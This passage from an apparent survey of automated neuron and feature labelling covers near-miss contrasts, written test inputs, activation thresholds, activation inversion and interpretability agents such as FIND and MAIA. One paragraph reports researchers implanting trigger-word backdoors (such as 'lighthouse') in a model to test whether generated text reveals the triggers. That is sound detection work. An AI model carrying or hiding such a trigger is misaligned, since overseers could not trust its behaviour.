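It is partly right that weak activations are noise and that the strongest ones show what a unit is for. The best evidence for and against this view comes from vision models. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection from single concepts to short formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but it still uses only the top 0.5 percent of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) builds on this method by dividing all of a unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searching for the best formula of three concepts in each. A faster search cut the time for one range from about an hour per unit to under two minutes.

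The table gives their averages for an image classifier. Overlap is intersection over union, as in Network Dissection. Coverage is the share, among images with activity in the range, in which the formula's concepts overlap the active region.

| Activations explained | Overlap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5 percent only (Mu and Andreas's method) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Highest of five ranges | 0.09 | 0.21 |
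| Second highest | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Second lowest | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Average of the five | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Much of the new method's apparent gain between the first and last rows, a doubling of overlap and a quadrupling of coverage, comes from uninformative labels. In the lowest range, 93 percent of the formulas were of the type "black OR blue OR grey", which fits nearly every photograph. The method produced the same formulas on untrained networks, so these labels are what the search returns when there is nothing to find. They made up 37 percent of the formulas in the second-lowest range and almost none in the top three.

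The middle ranges have real labels, and these cover more of the activity than a label from the top does. Some units become more specific as activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Others respond to different things in different ranges, like unit 368, which responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent of units polysemantic over the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent at the top. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because five labels give more chances for a mismatch than one, and La Rosa and colleagues call their judgment subjective. But preliminary experiments also suggested that the network uses several ranges in its decisions, which would be unlikely if everything below the top were noise.

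### Repairs that need no new inputs

Some of these errors are fixable with the corpus a researcher already has, or with a second one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora, which would have exposed all three labels for neuron 221. Ranking each corpus separately is better than pooling them, because the corpus with the highest activations can take all the top places in a pooled ranking and hide the disagreement between corpora.

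Researchers can sample exemplars from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. For the recipe unit, a researcher could sort the 1,000 active inputs into five groups of 200 by activation and take four from each. A fifth of the active inputs are recipes, so the 20 exemplars would contain about four recipes on average instead of 20, and the explainer would have to find a description that also covers the furniture and the first aid. EleutherAI compared the two sampling methods for its open pipeline and found that explanations from a broader sample covered more varied excerpts but sometimes fit the top ones less well. Another drawback, seen in the "black OR blue OR grey" labels, is that the weakest activations may have no pattern and only make the label vaguer.

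Range sampling can raise recall but does little for precision, because all the sampled inputs activate the unit. The explainer still gets none of the 200 recipes that don't activate it.

To make an explanation more precise, the explainer needs near misses, which are inactive inputs that look like the active ones. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) find them with CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to a picture and a caption that fits it. For each top image, they look for the most similar image in the collection that activates the unit less than average.

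They use the near misses in two ways. In the first, they show a vision-language model a grid of top images and a grid of near misses and ask what only the top images contain. For 200 SAE features with three labels each, the number of distinct labels rose from 390 to 529 out of 600. The labels also predicted activations better for all but one of the explainer models, by over 18 percent in the best case.

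The other way is arithmetic. Write **p** for CLIP's list of numbers for a top image, **n** for its near miss, both scaled to length 1, and **p** · **n** for their similarity. The method replaces **p** with

**p** − γ(**p** · **n**)**n**

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the shared content to remove. It then averages the results over the top images, giving more weight to higher activations, and picks the label with the closest match.

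Suppose that CLIP had only two dimensions, "web" and "spider". A photograph of a spider on its web might be **p** = (0.6, 0.8), and a near miss showing only a spider would be **n** = (0, 1). The label "spider" matches **p** better than "web" does, by 0.8 to 0.6. The similarity **p** · **n** is 0.8, so subtracting the near miss with γ = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "web" becomes the best match. Something similar happened with a real SAE feature. Older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", although pictures of spiders barely activated it and one of its top images showed a web without a spider. The new method chose "spider web", and pictures of spider webs activated the feature strongly.

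The subtraction can also remove too much. The near misses for an elephant feature were other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting what they had in common with elephants removed the concept of an animal, and the best remaining label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the method returned "African elephant".

How much the method improves labels depends on the measure. Bouanani and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures from each label and recorded how strongly these activated the unit. By that measure, the new method's labels were 14 percent better than those of the method it extends and 6 percent better than those of another common method. On real images from the whole activation range, a competing method that fits its labels to that range did better, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.24. This makes sense because the new method uses near misses to correct labels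 that are too broad, but its positive examples are still the top 30 images.

Skin lesions were harder because CLIP gives all the photographs similar embeddings. The average similarity between top images and near misses was 0.96, so full subtraction removed most of the useful content. With the standard diagnostic labels, full subtraction scored 0.12, while a method without near misses scored 0.21. The best result in the test was 0.25, from half-strength subtraction with extra labels that a language model had written from both sets of images.

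A polysemantic unit's exemplars are better split into groups, because a single label for all of them will be either vague or wrong for some. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) sorts a vision neuron's top 100 images into clusters and computes a separate direction for each. The images in a cluster match their own direction much better than they match the neuron, which is expected because the direction was computed from those images.

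For language models, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the explanation instead of the exemplars. A language model writes a broad description of the top excerpts, and another call breaks the description into single conditions. The system groups similar conditions, keeps one per group and rewrites it up to five times to raise its simulation score. In three models, the method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer and model. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

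That gain is over the same system without the rewriting step. The comparison with an outside method, by Choi and colleagues, only sets the descriptions side by side. In one of these examples, the number of meanings is also doubtful. The older description of a Llama neuron was names of American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gives the neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each meaning roughly includes the one before it, so they look like one concept at three levels of detail. The method also uses only text with high activations, so it can't find a meaning that appears only at lower ones.

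### What a corpus cannot separate

All these repairs involve choosing among existing inputs. Suppose that two properties, A and B, always occur together in the corpus. The labels "A" and "B" then cover the same inputs, so their recall, precision and F1 are equal however a researcher samples, groups or reweights those inputs.

If every pair of digits around a colon in the corpus is a time, no choice of examples can correct the explanation "clock times" for the timetable unit. Near misses, which are similar inputs that don't activate the unit, have the same limit. If every photographed spider sits on a web, the corpus has no picture of a spider alone, and the closest inactive image will show some other small creature. Another corpus helps only if it happens to contain the missing combination of features.

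Rare combinations are nearly as hard to find as absent ones. Suppose that Bible references such as "John 3:16" appear once in ten million tokens. A scan of two million tokens, about the size of the sample behind a typical Neuronpedia page, would have an 82 percent chance of missing them. A scan of 20 million tokens would probably find one or two, but among thousands of clock times. If the unit is active on 10,000 excerpts and the explainer sees 40 of them, a particular Bible reference has a 0.4 percent chance of being included. A researcher who already suspects that the unit responds to the colon can write a sentence containing a Bible reference and run the model once.

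## Writing and editing inputs to test a label

Before writing a test sentence, a researcher has to work out what the label predicts. "Clock times" clearly covers "7:45", but it may or may not cover "noon" or a stopwatch reading. Many labels are vaguer. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of the OpenAI labels for GPT-2 XL. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", but it is unclear whether question marks count. A label is ready for testing once two people using it would sort sentences into active and inactive in the same way.

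### Kinds of test input

Positive tests, which are inputs that fit the label, show whether the label is too broad. They should vary in everything the label doesn't mention. If ten tests of "clock times" are all about trains and the unit activates on every one, it may still respond only to times that appear with trains.

Boundary tests show whether a label is too narrow or names the wrong property. To create them, the researcher can list rival labels that fit the same exemplars and, for each rival, write a sentence that fits it but not the label being tested. The Bible verse was such a test for "clock times". A sentence about gardening is a poor boundary test because hardly any plausible label predicts activity on it.

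A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. "The dentist can see you at 7:45" and "The dentist can see you at 7.45" differ only in the punctuation between the digits. If the activations are 8.1 and 0.2, the colon matters. Two unrelated sentences with those activations would show much less, because they differ in many words. Changing one character can change several tokens, so it helps to check how the model splits both sentences into tokens.

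Pairs can also show whether a unit responds to wording or to meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests SAE features that seem to respond to reasoning. A language model is given a feature's most active tokens and some reasoning passages, then looks for two kinds of counterexample: text that activates the feature and contains the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of activating passages that leave the feature inactive. For instance, "reasoning" is the wrong label for a feature that activates on "therefore" in a shopping list but stays inactive when a proof uses "so" instead.

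Researchers can test a model's whole vocabulary by placing one token at a time in a short template. Liu and colleagues put each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, directly after the marker that opens a text, to see which tokens activate a feature without any context. One feature did not activate on any of them, but adding the word "Despite" before each token made it activate on 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance".

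A template scan can replace the corpus as the starting point for a label. On 100 features, labels that began with a single-template scan averaged 88.5 percent after revision, compared with 91.4 percent for labels that began with Neuronpedia's exemplars, on a score that combines the positive and boundary tests explained below. Most of the gap came from positive tests, perhaps because a single token gives little information about the context a feature depends on. Scanning for one feature took an average of 0.59 million token positions, including follow-up scans, compared with 4.72 million for the Neuronpedia corpus. Scanning for all 100 features took 8.79 million positions, while the corpus total stayed at 4.72 million because one pass covers every feature.

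For vision models, an image generator can produce combinations that a photo collection lacks, such as a spider on a bare table. But the generator also adds a background, lighting and other objects that the researcher didn't specify, and one trained on photographs of spiders on webs may add a web. Editing a photograph gives better control. The researcher removes the spider from a photograph that activates the unit and changes nothing else. The original and edited photographs then form a minimal pair, provided that the edit leaves no visible traces.

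### When a unit counts as active

Counting successes requires a threshold τ. The unit counts as active if its activation at any token is above τ. Huang and colleagues set τ to zero. Some SAEs have their own threshold and set any smaller value to zero, so that threshold is the natural choice for their features. A stricter option is to set τ to a fraction of the unit's highest activation in a corpus.

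The choice can greatly change the results. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eight texts for each of 1,998 SAE features and counted the features that no text activated.

| A feature counts as active if its activation is above | Features that no text activated |
|---|---|
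| the SAE's own threshold | 11.6% |
| 10 percent of its corpus maximum | 12.4% |
| 50 percent of its corpus maximum | 24.6% |
| its corpus maximum | 71.6% |

The first two thresholds give nearly the same result. The last one requires written text to activate the unit more strongly than the best corpus example does, which is far more than a label needs to predict.

Unrelated text helps check the threshold. If a neuron has activations of up to 1.2 on ordinary sentences, a threshold of zero will count almost every test as active, whatever the label. De Schamphelaere and colleagues got such a baseline without writing extra texts, by measuring each feature on the texts written for all the other features.

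Raising the threshold makes boundary tests easier to pass and positive tests harder, so a researcher should choose the threshold before seeing the results. Liu and colleagues compute a new threshold for each explanation but give no formula, which makes their scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

### Activation coverage and boundary rejection

Liu and colleagues summarize the two sets of tests with two fractions:

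Activation coverage = positive tests with activation above τ / all positive tests

Boundary rejection = boundary tests with activation at or below τ / all boundary tests

Their input score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

The score is zero if both fractions are zero. To pass, an explanation needs at least 0.8 on each fraction separately.

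Take the timetable unit again, which responds to digits on either side of a colon, and suppose that its label is "times and schedules". A language model writes ten positive tests. Nine contain a time such as "8:30" and activate the unit, while "The library opens at noon" does not. The ten boundary tests contain numbers that aren't times. Four are prices and distances, which leave the unit inactive. The other six are Bible verses, match results and ratios written with a colon, and all of them activate it. Coverage is 0.9 and rejection is 0.4, so the score is

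2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.55

The ordinary average would be 0.65. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so success on easy positive tests can't make up for failed boundary tests.

The researcher narrows the label to "clock times written in digits", and the language model writes 20 new tests. Eight of the ten positive tests activate the unit, the exceptions being "7 pm" and "0745". Nine of the boundary tests give times in words, such as "half past seven", and leave the unit inactive. The tenth is a football result of 3:2, which activates it. The score is now

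2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85

The narrower label passes, but it still excludes the six sentences with verses, results and ratios, which activate the unit. It would score 0.4 again on the old boundary tests. The score rose because the new boundary tests mostly use other kinds of input that the label excludes, and the unit happens to be inactive on those. The label "digits on either side of a colon" would have passed all 40 tests.

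A failed boundary test means something outside the label activates the unit, and making the label narrower can't change that. Narrowing helps when positive tests fail. Liu and colleagues describe a feature whose first label mixed the idea of adding with words for supplements in general. After five rounds, the label covered only words for adding, such as "append" and "bolt on", excluded "extra" and "supplementary", and scored 1.0. When too many boundary tests fail, their system adds explicit exclusions to the label and writes harder boundary tests. The old tests then need to be kept and sorted again under the new wording, because otherwise the score may improve only because the tests changed.

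Activation coverage is precision measured on written inputs. Boundary rejection differs from recall because it samples only inputs close to the label, so it misses any second meaning that is far from the first. Liu and colleagues describe a feature whose Neuronpedia exemplars were mostly the English word "the" and whose strongest token in the template scan was "InThe". Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew forms also activated it. The label "Italian prepositional articles", meaning words like "nel" and "nella", scored 1.0 on both coverage and rejection, although it leaves out most of the inputs known to activate the feature.

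### Corpus labels tested on written sentences

Huang and colleagues ran an early large test of exemplar labels on inputs written for the purpose. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 are the best-explained 0.6 percent of the model's neurons, so the selection favored the labels.

Their observational mode treats an explanation as the claim that the neuron activates on all strings that fit it and on no others. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. If the explanation was correct, the neuron should have activated on all of them. To find activating strings that the explanation leaves out, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. This search doesn't depend on anyone guessing the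 neuron's other meanings, so it can measure recall where boundary tests can't. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95 percent were valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the sentences that should have activated a neuron did not. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the strings that did activate a neuron did not fit its label. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels did contain information. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

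These labels had simulation scores of 0.8 or more, and within the group a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). As with the label "recipes", random excerpts seldom expose the error. In the researchers' example, the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron activates only on "2000". The simulation score uses five top excerpts, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

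1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score. When a language model writes tests from the label, about half of them contain "2001", which makes the precision of 0.5 obvious.

A possible defense is that the concept belongs to a group of neurons and the label describes the group. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking several neurons with similar explanations and using a weighted sum of their activations to predict which strings match the explanation. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. With randomly chosen neurons, it rose from 0.29 with one to 0.69 with 16. Most of the gain therefore came from using more neurons, and choosing them by label contributed little.

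In the intervention mode, the researchers swapped activations between prompts, as in the earlier example of "The year after 2023 is", but for many neurons at once. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers, comparing years, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They selected neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's score for the relevant explanation, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

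On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the output about as often as random neurons did. Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 percent of the effect, so relevant neurons existed, but the explanations did not identify them. Part of the failure may come from using single neurons as the unit of explanation, since the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the output as predicted.

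These error rates are for labels written in 2023 for the neurons of a 2019 model. SAE features and newer explainers may do much better, so 0.56 can't be taken as an estimate for a label on Neuronpedia today. The gap between simulation scores and precision is more general because it comes from how the test excerpts are chosen.

### Generating inputs automatically

Positive and boundary tests start from a label, but a program can also search for activating inputs without one. *Feature Visualization* does this for images by computing which pixel changes would raise the activation, though the resulting pictures can mislead.

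Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Methods such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) estimate which token swaps would raise the activation, try some of them, keep the best and repeat. The result is often a string that no person would write. A related method, EPO, favors fluent text as well as high activation. Both methods need a new search for every unit. In tests by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, the two methods took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as generating 64 texts with a trained model.

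That trained model is a modified copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters. It takes a direction in the original model's internal state as input and writes text that should activate it. The researchers call this activation inversion, since it goes from the activation back to the text. Training has two stages:

1. The copy learns from eight million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions are internal states recorded on web text, paired with the text that produced them. The other half are SAE directions, paired with their top corpus excerpts.
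2. In reinforcement learning, the copy writes eight texts for each direction, and the unmodified model reads them. The reward is high if the model's internal state at one of the last 16 tokens points in nearly the same direction as the target.

The measure of agreement is the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For an SAE feature with direction **v** and constant b, the activation at a token with internal state **h** is

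activation = max(0, |**v**| × |**h**| × cosine + b)

where |**v**| and |**h**| are the lengths of the two lists of numbers. If the lengths multiply to 40 and b is −10, a cosine of 0.2 gives no activation and a cosine of 0.5 gives an activation of 10. A higher cosine therefore generally means a higher activation, and anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it once.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the generator on 512 features of an SAE that it had not seen in training. They compared the activations with each feature's maximum on a corpus of 10 million tokens.

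| Texts written per feature | Features activated | Median share of corpus maximum | Corpus maximum exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.72 | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 0.88 | 31% |
| 64 | 94% | 0.97 | 46% |

With eight texts per feature, the generator usually came close to the best of 10 million tokens and beat it for nearly a third of the features. The researchers didn't run GCG on these features, but GCG reached higher cosines in an earlier comparison that used other features and another version of the generator. The generator may therefore not find the strongest possible input.

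The rate was much lower for rare features than for common ones. Eight texts activated 62 percent of features in the rarest quarter, compared with 97 to 98 percent in the other three quarters. On a larger SAE with two million narrower features, the rate ranged from 18 percent in the rarest quarter to 79 percent in the most common, so the 89 percent average is specific to the first SAE.

The generator's failure rate also depends on the type of feature. In a sample of about 2,000 features, it failed on 1.6 percent of those that respond to a topic and 4.5 percent of those that respond to a word, but 27 percent of those for numbers, 34 percent for repeated text and 38 percent for fixed templates. The invented timetable unit, with its digits and colon, would be among the harder cases.

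In the same sample, the features the generator missed were active a median of 2,760 times in a corpus of 60.8 million tokens, so text that activates them does exist. When the researchers showed an ordinary language model 16 corpus excerpts and asked for new examples, its texts activated 85 percent of the rarest quarter of features. The excerpts seem to contain information about context that the direction alone doesn't provide. If a corpus scan already exists, writing variations on the examples it found is the better way to get activating text for a rare feature.

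The researchers also tested the generator on directions they had added to the model themselves, so they knew what each one meant. They trained 32 small additions to the model, each of which makes it produce unrelated words when a trigger word such as "lighthouse" appears. When the generator was given the direction that detects a trigger, the trigger appeared in 69 percent of its texts. It appeared in 49 percent of the excerpts from corpus search, which covered 16 of the triggers. The 69 percent is an upper limit because the researchers tried both signs of each direction and kept the one that worked better. For 16 more additions triggered by a three-digit code, the generator never produced the code.

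### Labels written from generated examples

An input that strongly activates a feature may not be useful for labeling it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had the same explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, explain features using either the 16 top-activating corpus excerpts or the 16 most strongly activating of 64 generated texts. They scored each explanation on 40 new corpus excerpts, 20 that activated the feature and 20 that did not.

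| | From corpus excerpts | From generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy (chance is 0.50) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Fuzzing accuracy (chance is 0.50) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Activating excerpts recognized | 71% | 38% |
| Inactive excerpts rejected | 91% | 99% |

The labels from generated texts were clearly worse because they were too narrow. The last two rows show that they rarely match a wrong excerpt but miss most of the right ones. For example, one feature responds to reports of scientific findings in general. The generated texts that activated it most strongly were nearly all versions of one sentence, in which an analysis identifies dozens of known compounds. The label described that template and scored 0.62 on detection. The corpus excerpts covered genes, a cancer drug and earlier studies, and the label written from them scored 0.88.

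The training reward probably contributes to this, because it favors the single best match and does not reward variety. By one measure, eight generated texts contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight top corpus excerpts. Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 texts raised detection only to 0.69, which suggests that all 64 tend to show the same aspect of a feature.

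The comparison favors the corpus in some respects. The test excerpts came from the same kind of text as the corpus examples, and those examples were nearly twice as long in total as the generated ones. Nobody ran the reverse test, in which both kinds of label are used to predict activations on generated text. The explainer also refused to describe more features when given generated texts, although counting refusals as chance performance changes the detection scores only slightly, to 0.66 and 0.81. A fairer test might narrow the gap. But the labels from generated examples still missed 62 percent of the activating excerpts, which matters to someone who wants to know what a feature responds to in ordinary text.

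## Agents that test units in vision models

An interpretability agent can try a few inputs, read the activations and decide what to try next, as a person would. Its label for a real unit is hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. An early large test therefore used artificial functions whose correct labels the researchers had chosen themselves.

### Functions with known answers

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions. Most of them do arithmetic or rearrange letters. The functions most like a unit take a single word and return a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the word has to do with a hidden concept such as road transport. Of these, 140 have one concept and 60 have two, in imitation of polysemantic neurons. Behind each function is a language model, Vicuna-13B, with an instruction to answer 1 if the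 word fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The output is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had listed for a concept scored 0.85 on average and words from other concepts scored 0.08, so the functions mostly behave as intended.

The agent gets only the outputs for the words it tries. In one run, GPT-4 investigated the road transport function in four rounds.

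| Round | High or middling output | Output near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine |

GPT-4 concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This label is close but too broad, since a train is a ground vehicle and the output for "train" in round 3 was only 0.13. The agent never followed up on that result.

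The agent was also lucky to try "car" among its first six words. If only one common word in 500 fits the hidden concept, an agent that tries 30 words without any clue has a 6 percent chance of finding one that fits. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models tend to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which provide no clue if the concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*.

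The researchers compared three conditions to see how much a better start would help. In the first, the agent chose all its inputs. In the second, the same language model wrote a description from ten fixed examples, two that fit the function and eight that didn't, and could not test other inputs. In the third, the agent started with those ten examples and then ran its own experiments. To score each description, a separate language model used it to pick the right example out of three, ten times. Guessing would score about 0.33.

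The table gives results for the word functions and for relations, which map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. Some relations have a built-in exception, for example returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

| | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Agent started from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hidden concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
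| GPT-3.5, hidden concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For hidden concepts, the examples accounted for nearly all the improvement, and adding GPT-4's experiments to the examples didn't help. For relations, examples and experiments together did clearly better than either alone, probably because an exception for one continent is easy to miss in a list of ten examples.

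The benchmark favors fixed examples, though. People chose them to represent the concept, so they contain no coincidences like the one between trains and clock times. The scoring is also lenient, because a description of a function about Greek mythology only has to distinguish "Athena" from words like "skiing" and "GPU", and a much vaguer description could do that too. The 0.89 therefore measures how well a language model names a concept when the examples are good, and the top exemplars of a real unit are often worse.

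Besides its problems with search, the agent could misread its own data. In a run on a numeric function, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The output fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 1.23 at an input of 7, but GPT-4 reported that the drop came between −6 and 0. Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up outputs without running the function. Across the benchmark, even the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately.

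### How MAIA investigates a unit

Much of the same group at MIT then built MAIA, an agent for real vision models, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA runs on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, and does its experiments by writing short Python programs.

The programs treat the unit as a function. The agent specifies a model, a layer and a unit number, then passes in a list of images. For each image, it gets back the unit's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything dark except the most active region. Unlike MILAN, this method doesn't need a captioning model trained on human descriptions.

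The agent can combine this function with five kinds of tool:

- **Exemplars.** One call returns the 15 images with the highest activations from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- **Generation.** The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes a picture from a prompt that the agent writes.
- **Editing.** A second model, InstructPix2Pix, changes a generated picture according to an instruction.
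- **Description.** A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes the active regions or what several images have in common. It has no record of the earlier experiments, so the agent's current hypothesis can't influence the description.
- **Log.** The agent stores results that it wants to use in later rounds.

The prompt tells the agent to keep a list of hypotheses, some general and some specific, and to continue until it has confirmed or refuted each one. The agent ends with a description and a short label, joining several concepts with OR if the unit responds to more than one.

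An invented investigation shows how the tools are used together. Its numbers are made up, but MAIA did run an experiment comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

1. The agent asks for the exemplars. All 15 show men in evening dress, with the neck as the active region and activations between 11 and 14. It lists three hypotheses: bow ties, formal clothes and shirt collars.
2. It generates a man in a suit with a long tie, which gives 1.9, a child in a T-shirt and bow tie (12.1) and a cat in a bow tie (11.6). Formal clothes and collars no longer fit.
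3. It edits the picture of the cat, replacing the bow tie with a plain leather collar. The activation drops from 11.6 to 0.8, so the cat was not the cause.
4. It asks for a description of the active regions. The fresh copy of GPT-4V describes "a ribbon tied in a loop", which suggests a broader hypothesis. A gift box with a bow gives 12.5, a hair bow 11.9 and a loose coil of ribbon 1.4.
5. The agent returns the label "bows of ribbon or fabric".

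Anyone who saw only the exemplars would have chosen "bow tie". Without the exemplars, the agent might have generated images of dogs and cars for many rounds before it tried a bow. The edited image in step 3 and its original form a minimal pair, which a photo collection is unlikely to contain. In another experiment, MAIA used the editor to add antelope horns to a horse.

According to one line of the prompt, the agent should update its hypotheses only if the activations are higher than in earlier experiments. That rule fits badly with this way of working. In the timetable example, the most useful sentence mentioned a train but no time, and its activation was zero. An agent that followed the rule literally would not have changed its label after that result.

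### How well MAIA's labels predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues labelled 100 units in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, a conventional image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of these units with the same tools. They took a median of seven rounds per unit, and up to 39 for hard ones.

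To score each label, the researchers had a language model write seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. The labels from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts together produced 42 prompts per unit. For each label, another language model then picked the seven of these prompts that fit the label best and the seven that fit it least. DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, produced the images, and the researchers averaged the unit's activations over each group.

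Pooling prompts from different methods can catch incomplete labels. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, but one method labels it only "trains". If another method contributed a prompt about dogs, the selector may put that prompt among the seven worst fits for "trains". The resulting dog picture then activates the unit and raises the average for images that should leave it inactive. But if every method missed the dogs, the pool contains no prompts about them, and all the labels look fine.

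The table gives both averages, first for the seven best-fitting prompts and then for the seven worst. It includes CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's top images with words from a large vocabulary and runs no experiments.

| Source of the label | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
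| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(For MAIA on DINO, the paper prints 0.54 as the second average, but its own layer-by-layer figures average to −0.22.)

MAIA beat MILAN on all three models, but it did much better than CLIP-Dissect only on DINO, where most of its lead comes from a single layer. A good label should produce a large difference between the two averages. That difference was larger for CLIP-Dissect than for MAIA on both ResNet-152 (2.23 versus 2.17) and CLIP (1.81 versus 1.66).

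Raw averages also give the most weight to units with large activations. The researchers repeated the analysis for ResNet-152 and CLIP after dividing each unit's activations by its own 95th percentile. On the best-fitting prompts, MAIA then scored 1.63 on ResNet-152 and CLIP-Dissect scored 1.55. On CLIP, MAIA scored 1.90 and CLIP-Dissect scored 1.89. CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, therefore came close to MAIA on two of the three models.

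MAIA's lead over MILAN comes mainly from later layers. In ResNet-152, the best-fitting prompts averaged 7.10 for MAIA and 5.41 for MILAN in the last layer tested, but the two were nearly equal in the first four. Units in late layers tend to respond to objects, which are easy to name and easy for an image generator to draw. A unit that responds to an edge at a certain angle is harder for an agent to test.

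In a further test, crowdworkers read a unit's description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet photographs activated it.

| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA's descriptions were again more useful than MILAN's, by 8 to 19 points. They were less useful than the experts' on every model, though MAIA and the experts had scored similarly on generated images for DINO and CLIP. The experts had the same tools as MAIA, so the difference comes from which experiments each ran and how they interpreted the results.

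The researchers also made 85 synthetic neurons whose correct labels were known, using an object detector that finds whatever a text prompt names. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two. Others respond to one concept only if a second is present, for example to a dog only if there is a leash. Human judges saw the correct label and two candidates, and chose the candidate that matched it better. They chose MAIA's label over MILAN's in 73 percent of trials and over the human experts' in 53 percent.

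The agent's near tie with the experts is some evidence that it handles clean concepts about as well as people do. Every synthetic neuron responds to something an object detector can find from a short phrase, so these neurons are well suited to an agent whose main tool generates images from short phrases. The group left out units for edges or wheel-and-spoke patterns because the detector could not imitate them.

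### Finding units that ignore the background

A more practical experiment used Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of pictures of four dog breeds, to test whether the labels help improve a model. In the training pictures, each breed appears against a particular background, such as snow or jungle, and in the test pictures the pairings change. A classifier that has learned to recognize snow instead of the breed therefore fails on the test pictures.

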